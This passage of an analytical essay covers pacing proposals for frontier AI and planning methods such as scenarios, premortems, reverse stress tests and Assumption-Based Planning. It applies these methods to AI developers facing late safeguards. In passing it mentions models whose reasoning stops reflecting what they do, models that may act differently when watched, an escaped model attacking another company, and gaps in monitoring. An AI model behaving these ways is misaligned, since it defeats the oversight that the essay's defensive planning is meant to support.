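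They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but a limit based on it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as roughly equal.

Perplexity also doesn't measure alignment. Altman and Brockman partly address this by making the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is the right sort of condition, because the limit would tighten if alignment research fell behind. But the condition would need a careful definition, because after Google's training accident, people could read the model's reasoning as easily as before, even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

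Constantin points out that the proposal does not include a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promises concrete policy proposals for pacing and says the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. For now, the most widely shared commitment is a voluntary White House accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. They agreed to internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering making the terms binding.

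### Competition law and conflicts of interest

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are not a dependable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

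A writer for the legal site Lawfare argues that uncertainty about these rules, whether justified or not, already discourages AI developers from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is worst for a coordinated pause. The writer quotes a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. No company will go first if each waits for the others and their lawyers advise them not to discuss it.

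This objection is fairly easy to meet in advance. Companies that obey a law requiring them to wait have not made an agreement with each other, which is one advantage of Amodei's November plan over a private deal. Regulators could also say which kinds of cooperation they will allow. Anthropic has asked them to do this, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Both steps take time, so the work has to begin before anyone needs the pause.

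Some critics object to who is proposing the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

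Only some of the rules would favor the leader. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect Anthropic from new competitors. But a wait before using a much stronger model would first affect the company with the strongest model, and rivals could catch up in the meantime. Either way, Karpf's point is an argument for letting a government set the pace, as Amodei's law would, and a good reason for legislators to take advice from people who don't own shares in an AI company.

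### Rivals abroad

Slowing down at home could also give another country the lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of China because the leading countries will shape the rules. It argues that democracies can currently stay ahead because they have more computing power. Amodei thinks companies can pace themselves without losing that lead. The November essay adds that the United States should keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China.

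Pacing among democracies can work if their lead over China is longer than the delay in alignment research. If American developers are nine months ahead and their safeguards are six months late, they can wait for the safeguards and still be three months ahead. If the safeguards are fifteen months late, the lead runs out first, and the developers must either continue without safeguards or fall behind. Waiting out a delay that long without falling behind would require China's cooperation.

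For that reason, some critics want negotiations to include everyone from the start. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Amodei, argues that risks on the scale he describes require rules beyond one coalition, and that democracies weaken their own standing if they write rules to exclude others. It recommends a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. IFP suggests using existing US-China talks to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to check compliance. There has been a little progress, since Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

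### The case for stopping

Others think pacing is much too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers usually learn by correcting failures. They argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence, so methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on it the first time. They want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence and monitor large collections of AI chips. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

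On this view, 90 days or even two years would make little difference, because researchers would spend the time on methods that can't work. The view also greatly weakens the argument about China, since a system that nobody controls is no safer for the country that builds it first.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits. Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will still hold for far more capable ones. Amodei thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about alignment, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail when they matter most. By assuming approximate continuity, Google DeepMind is betting that Amodei is right on this question.

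Amodei also writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the plainest fallback that any of these companies has offered for a failure of alignment research. It is weaker than Anthropic's 2023 position that it should assume it might be in a bad scenario until it had evidence to the contrary. Now the company will continue until it is persuaded that safe development is impossible. The evidence may stay ambiguous for years, and the company would keep developing AI during that time.

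## Whether methods for testing assumptions work

Anthropic has promised to stop if it comes to believe it can't build AI safely. Keeping that promise depends on its executives recognizing evidence against their own strategy. Planners have invented several methods for getting people to do that. There is reasonable evidence that some help people imagine trouble, but much less that they get organizations to spend money preparing for it.

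### Shell before the oil crisis

In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced a computerized planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. Wack (1985) describes in *Scenarios* how he and his fellow planners replaced it with *scenario planning*, in which managers test their strategy against several different futures instead of one forecast.

The planners' first attempt, in 1971, combined obvious uncertainties, such as the rate of economic growth, into four possible futures, but top managers couldn't see how to use them to make decisions. The planners then tried to separate what was still uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. Wack compares what was settled to a flood after heavy rain at the top of the Ganges, when anyone who knows the river can say which towns the water will reach and in how many days.

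The planners went through the oil-exporting countries one at a time and asked how much oil each had and how much income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the income. Saudi Arabia had enough oil to meet the growth in demand, but it would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The planners concluded that exporters would hold back production and that prices would rise sharply by the end of 1975.

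In September 1972 they presented this conclusion to top management, together with scenarios in which oil stayed plentiful. One of these, which they called "three miracles", described what Shell's existing plans required. Explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil region at once, although Shell's staff gave each region only a 30 percent chance. With five regions and independent odds, the chance of success in all of them would be about 0.2 percent. The exporters would have to pump as much as their customers wanted. And there could be no wars or accidents, because nobody would have spare capacity to replace the lost supply.

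This was a clever way to expose an assumption the strategy depended on, because managers had to defend the comfortable future instead of merely doubting the unpleasant one. Wack writes that it got top management's attention, but that in the following months "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centers were really acting on the scenarios.

In 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain and told each part of the company what it would mean. They told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that they should prepare for slow growth. They also estimated how much Shell would regret preparing if the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, which is one way to estimate the cost of a hedge. That October, Arab exporters began an oil embargo, which Wack says soon convinced any managers who still had doubts.

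Shell (2013) later wrote that the crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. Michael Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist in January 1974, gives a less flattering account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He recalls that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price of Saudi oil was above $11. The scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake by suggesting that costly oil would make nuclear power attractive. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new type of reactor, and it gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

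*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archive, describes much of the later praise for the company's scenarios as hyperbole. It also argues that Shell used the scenarios partly to influence policymakers, since it shared early ones with British and American officials to alert them to the growing power of oil exporters.

Nobody has compared Shell's decisions with those of a similar oil company that lacked scenarios, so it is hard to say how much scenarios improved Shell's results. I find Wack's figure of one-third the most convincing evidence in the dispute, because he had good reason to report a higher one. It suggests that scenarios can prompt some preparation for an event that a company's strategy assumes away, but most of the organization may wait until the event happens.

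The effect also faded. For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed nearly all the surviving veterans of Shell's scenario work. They found that the company had nearly shut it down at least three times, and that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s. In 1988, a new head of the team responded by interviewing executives at length about their concerns before writing anything. This made the scenarios more relevant to executives, but a team that starts from their concerns may find it harder to raise topics they would rather avoid.

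### When leaders reject the scenario

NASA's Johnson Space Center, which manages American human spaceflight, is a more direct test of whether scenarios can overcome a strategy. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of the center. The study's leader had spent more than thirty years at NASA. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three futures that allowed for the growth of commercial and foreign spaceflight.

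At a retreat in 2006, the center's leaders rejected the scenarios. Many of them considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. The leaders wrote their own alternatives, which kept the traditional assumptions. In 2020, SpaceX, a private company, began flying NASA astronauts.

The leaders did gradually adopt one of the team's ideas, that the center should bring NASA's work together with that of commercial and foreign partners, and they formed alliances on that basis. But an idea that takes years to win acceptance would be of little use to an AI developer that expects to reach a capability threshold in 24 months.

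Scenario exercises may sometimes fail because they frighten people who see no better option. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compare a successful exercise with an unsuccessful one at a company they call Beta. Before the unsuccessful one, researchers interviewed Beta's nine senior managers. One said the company would not exist in ten years if it carried on as it was. But the managers thought they lacked the skills for any new business. Some said there was no rush, and some said the decision belonged to the board.

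Wright and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory of difficult decisions. People who see serious danger both in carrying on and in changing course, and who have no hope of finding a better solution, tend to postpone the decision, pass it to somebody else, or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. A vivid scenario of failure can therefore strengthen their attachment to the existing strategy.

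Two cases are thin evidence for the theory, but if it is right, it would help explain why AI developers find it so awkward to plan for alignment research running late. The obvious response is to stop development, which they believe would give the lead to less careful rivals. A scenario exercise would then be more useful if it also offered a response they could accept, such as paying for security work or negotiating a joint slowdown in advance.

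If a government requires companies to use scenarios, nobody has to justify asking for them, but companies may treat the requirement as paperwork. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of mandated climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the exercise as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a definite change in their investments, business or risk management.

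Scenarios are therefore best at correcting a view of the future that people hold without much thought. They do little to change the minds of managers who have a stake in that view, and they don't ensure that anyone acts afterwards.

### Premortems

In a *premortem*, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the procedure as the psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007. The leader explains the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite or cautious to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason until they have a complete list. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

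Many people who recommend premortems say the method makes teams 30 percent better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein's *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a project premortem*, says that people who imagined an outcome had already happened became 30 percent better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it.

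Collins points out that people in the study who imagined an event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined it as merely possible. The study did not assess whether the reasons were good. A team that lists 13 possible causes instead of 10 may have found the one that matters, or it may have added three unlikely ones.

Klein later helped test the method in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. Some did a premortem, while others used methods such as listing pros and cons or only cons. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

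Lower confidence is useful when planners were overconfident, as they often are, but it does not show that the plan improved. The rebound in confidence is also hard to interpret, because it would be justified if the solutions were real but dangerous if nobody carried them out. The students in the study by Newby-Clark and colleagues wrote detailed pessimistic stories without changing their predictions.

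A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is better evidence because it measured the quality of the risks people found. They divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams did a premortem, and others did ordinary brainstorming. Expert reviewers judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people on the real project had missed.

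*Premortem light* reports a similar benefit from a shorter version. Teams used it for half of a set of challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, and took no longer overall.

These results are encouraging, but the participants had little to lose by criticizing the plans. Klein's anecdotes suggest that the method can also help when people have more to lose. In one military project, a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the software would not run properly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Asking everyone why the plan might fail makes criticism part of the job during the exercise.

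That protection ends if people outside the group learn of the premortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results, or just the fact that one took place, may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy. They therefore worked "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". Philip Hammond described the same fear of leaks after the Brexit vote. Secrecy makes it safer to speak, but without a record nobody can later check who was supposed to fix what. A premortem can improve a team's judgment and make its members franker with each other, but it doesn't change the penalties outside the room.

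### Reference-class forecasting

Scenarios and premortems rely on people imagining trouble, while reference-class forecasting uses records of how often it has happened. A planner collects data on similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of another overrun to a chosen level.

In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI calculated for Britain's Department for Transport how much to add to the cost estimates of new projects. Based on past rail projects, a new one needed an extra 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. A line estimated at £100 million would therefore need a budget of £140 million or £157 million, depending on how much risk the government would accept.

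The method seems to improve cost estimates. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on data from real projects, mostly in construction, and found that it forecast costs more accurately than two standard techniques. It works less well when the past projects differ a lot from the new one. In Edinburgh, consultants used it to raise the estimate for a proposed tram line from £320 million to about £400 million. The city did not build the line as planned, and instead opened a single shortened line in 2014 for £776 million, against an earlier budget of £545 million. The change of route makes this a poor test of the forecast, but it shows that an overrun can be much larger than an allowance that looked sensible.

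An AI developer could apply the method to its safeguards. Suppose that, of its last ten safety projects, half took no more than 1.4 times as long as planned and eight took no more than 1.7 times as long. A safeguard scheduled for 18 months would have an even chance of being ready within about 25 months and an 80 percent chance within about 31. Both dates are too late if the developer expects to reach the threshold in 24 months.

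This would help a developer that sincerely believed in 18 months. It is much less useful for research that depends on a discovery nobody has made, since there is no good set of past cases. An insincere planner who needs a low figure can also get around it by choosing flattering past projects, or by reducing the original estimate to make room for the addition. Having an outsider select the cases would make this harder.

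### Starting from failure

An ordinary stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a particular shock, such as a 20 percent fall in house prices. A *reverse stress test* starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring these tests in 2010. The bank first defines the point at which its business would stop working, which may come well before it runs out of capital, because customers and lenders can lose confidence. It then looks for events that could take it there, judges how likely they are, and decides whether to reduce the risk.

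Suppose a bank has $170 billion of deposits and can raise $40 billion in a day. It fails if customers withdraw more than about 24 percent of their money in a day. The test has not yet proposed a scenario, so the managers can't dismiss this result as too extreme. They have to ask what might make a quarter of the money leave at once. For example, most of the deposits might belong to a few thousand companies that talk to one another.

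Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank with many such customers, failed in roughly this way. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had repeatedly failed its own ordinary stress tests for a shortage of cash. Its managers had also changed some assumptions in their risk measurements, which made the risks look smaller.

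Banks seldom publish their reverse stress tests, so there is little public evidence of how often the tests change a decision. The main advantage of these tests is that people see how the organization could fail before they argue about the odds. Because every bank has to run one, doing so doesn't suggest that a particular bank is in trouble. But a bank that can adjust an ordinary stress test until it passes can presumably also design a reverse test that finds only unlikely causes of failure.

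An AI developer might start by assuming that one of its models has attacked another company during a test. Staff would then work backwards, asking which models could reach the internet and which of those nobody was watching. At OpenAI in early 2026, those questions would have led staff to the tests its monitoring did not cover, without their having to estimate the probability of an attack.

### The war games before Midway

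An exercise can produce the right warning and still fail if the people in charge of the plan also control the result. In the standard example, Japanese naval officers aboard the battleship Yamato held war games in early May 1942 to rehearse an attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the chief of staff of the fleet that had drawn up the plan, presided over the games.

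In one of the war games, American planes based on Midway bombed the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which sank only Kaga. Kaga later returned for the next stage of the games. In the real battle a month later, the Americans sank both ships and two other carriers.

Historians have reason to be careful with this story, which comes mainly from a book that Okumiya and another officer, Mitsuo Fuchida, published in Japan in 1951, when both had cause to blame their superiors for the defeat. *Shattered Sword* (2005), by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, used Japanese records to show that Fuchida's account of the battle was wrong on important points, including his claim that the carriers were about to launch a decisive attack when the American bombs hit. These errors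 weaken the book as a source, but they don't show that the story of the war games is false, and Okumiya was at the games as an umpire.

Ugaki's ruling may also have been reasonable. In the real battle, planes based on Midway scored no hits on the Japanese carriers, so nine hits was far too many. The bombers that sank the carriers flew from American carriers, which Japanese planners had not expected to arrive so early. According to the same book, Ugaki himself asked what the fleet would do if enemy carriers appeared while its planes were attacking Midway, and got only a vague answer.

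The fleet did hedge by keeping about half its planes armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, its commander ordered crews to rearm those planes for a second strike on Midway. Shortly afterwards, a scout reported American ships.

If the story is roughly true, the mistake was to let Ugaki both defend the plan and rule on its results. An independent umpire would help. So would a rule that the original result be kept on file with any correction and the reason for it, so that others could judge whether Ugaki was correcting an unlucky dice roll or protecting his plan. Organizers can also avoid a damaging result by leaving out the difficult part, as they did with Cygnus, a British influenza exercise whose scenario began too late in the outbreak for anyone to try containment.

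Exercises like these are better than the other methods at exposing plans that exist only on paper, because people have to carry out at least part of the plan. But the same incentives that discouraged preparation also affect the exercises.

### The "day after" exercises

AI companies now run exercises too. In the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

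According to Curi, these exercises are about a public and political revolt after such an event, and the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but to find this difficult because so much of the economy depends on building it.

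An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare for different circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

The companies have at least not assumed the catastrophe away. Briefing legislators could be a sensible precaution, since Britain's draft pandemic law saved time in 2020. But the people doing the briefing have an interest in which laws pass, much as Shell did when it shared its scenarios with governments. According to Curi, the exercises also mostly start after the imagined harm has happened, so they may prepare a company for a hostile hearing without making an attack less likely.

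OpenAI's spokesperson did not say whether an exercise had ever changed a budget, a deadline or anyone's authority. Such changes would be the best evidence that the exercises work. A more useful drill would also start earlier: staff could let a harmless test agent break a rule without warning the people on duty, and time how long those people take to stop it. This might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September.

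### Assumption-Based Planning, step by step

RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, the source of terms such as *signpost* and *hedging action*, is a five-step method for linking doubts about the future to actions that address them.

1. **List the important assumptions.** Planners go through the plan and ask what must be true for each action to make sense. A developer that schedules its safeguards for month 18 is assuming that it won't need them sooner.
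2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** For each load-bearing assumption, they ask whether any plausible event could overturn it during the life of the plan.
3. **Define signposts.** Planners choose at least one for each vulnerable assumption, and it has to appear early enough to leave time to respond.
4. **Define shaping actions.** A developer could limit how much larger it makes each training run, for instance, so that its models improve more steadily.
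5. **Define hedging actions.** Planners work out what they would do if the assumption failed, and pick out whatever has to start now.

The evidence for Assumption-Based Planning comes mostly from RAND's own experience of using it, and there seem to be no controlled comparisons with ordinary planning. The reasoning behind it is easier to defend. In the second step, for example, planners consider only whether an assumption could plausibly fail, so they can agree to watch it while disagreeing about how likely it is to fail.

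The table below is an example with an invented developer and invented figures. The developer expects its models to reach a dangerous threshold in 24 months, after their abilities double three times, once every eight months. Its safeguards will take 18 months. It spends $2 billion a year on computing to run its models internally. The five steps don't give anybody money or the authority to act, so the table adds both.

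| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Hedging action | Who has authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities grow steadily | The measured doubling time falls below seven months | Isolate test computers and monitor every run that uses tools, starting now | The head of security can suspend any run, and only the board can restart it | $400 million a year for monitoring |
| Alignment research keeps pace | By month 9, auditors find fewer than eight of ten flaws that another team has hidden in test models | Set aside money for a twelve-month halt, and agree with customers and investors on what would happen during it | The head of alignment can block the next large training run, and only the board can overrule this | A $3 billion reserve, which costs $300 million a year if the money could have earned 10 percent elsewhere |

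The first signpost comes from the developer's own schedule. The safeguards will be ready in time only if three doublings take at least 18 months, so the plan fails if the doubling time drops below six months. Setting the signpost at seven months leaves some time to react. A developer with this signpost would have had to respond at once in February 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7.

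The $400 million annual cost of monitoring is based on OpenAI's estimate that it requires roughly 20 percent extra computing. Suppose an attack by an escaped model would cost the developer $4 billion in delays and legal claims, and monitoring would prevent three-quarters of that loss. Monitoring would pay for itself if the chance of an attack were above about 13 percent a year ($400 million divided by $3 billion). This calculation excludes harm to anyone outside the company.

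The second signpost is weaker. It tests whether auditors can find flaws that their colleagues planted, which is better than counting bad behavior because it doesn't rely on a model to behave naturally when it may know it is being watched. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score would be only modest reassurance. A bad score would be more informative, because a developer has little reason to trust auditors to find other flaws if they can't find the planted ones.

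Filling in a table like this makes it harder to mistake having a document for being prepared, because a blank under "who has authority" is easy to see. It can also correct an honest misjudgment by making someone compare the schedule with the measurements. But a manager who needs an assumption to be true can leave it off the list in the first step, or set the signpost's threshold where it will never trigger a warning. The head of security may also hesitate to suspend a run if their bonus depends on the next launch.

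A developer could reduce this problem by letting an outside evaluator choose the tests, take the measurements and publish the date a signpost is reached. The developer's executives might still decide to carry on, but they would have to explain their decision to people who had seen the result.
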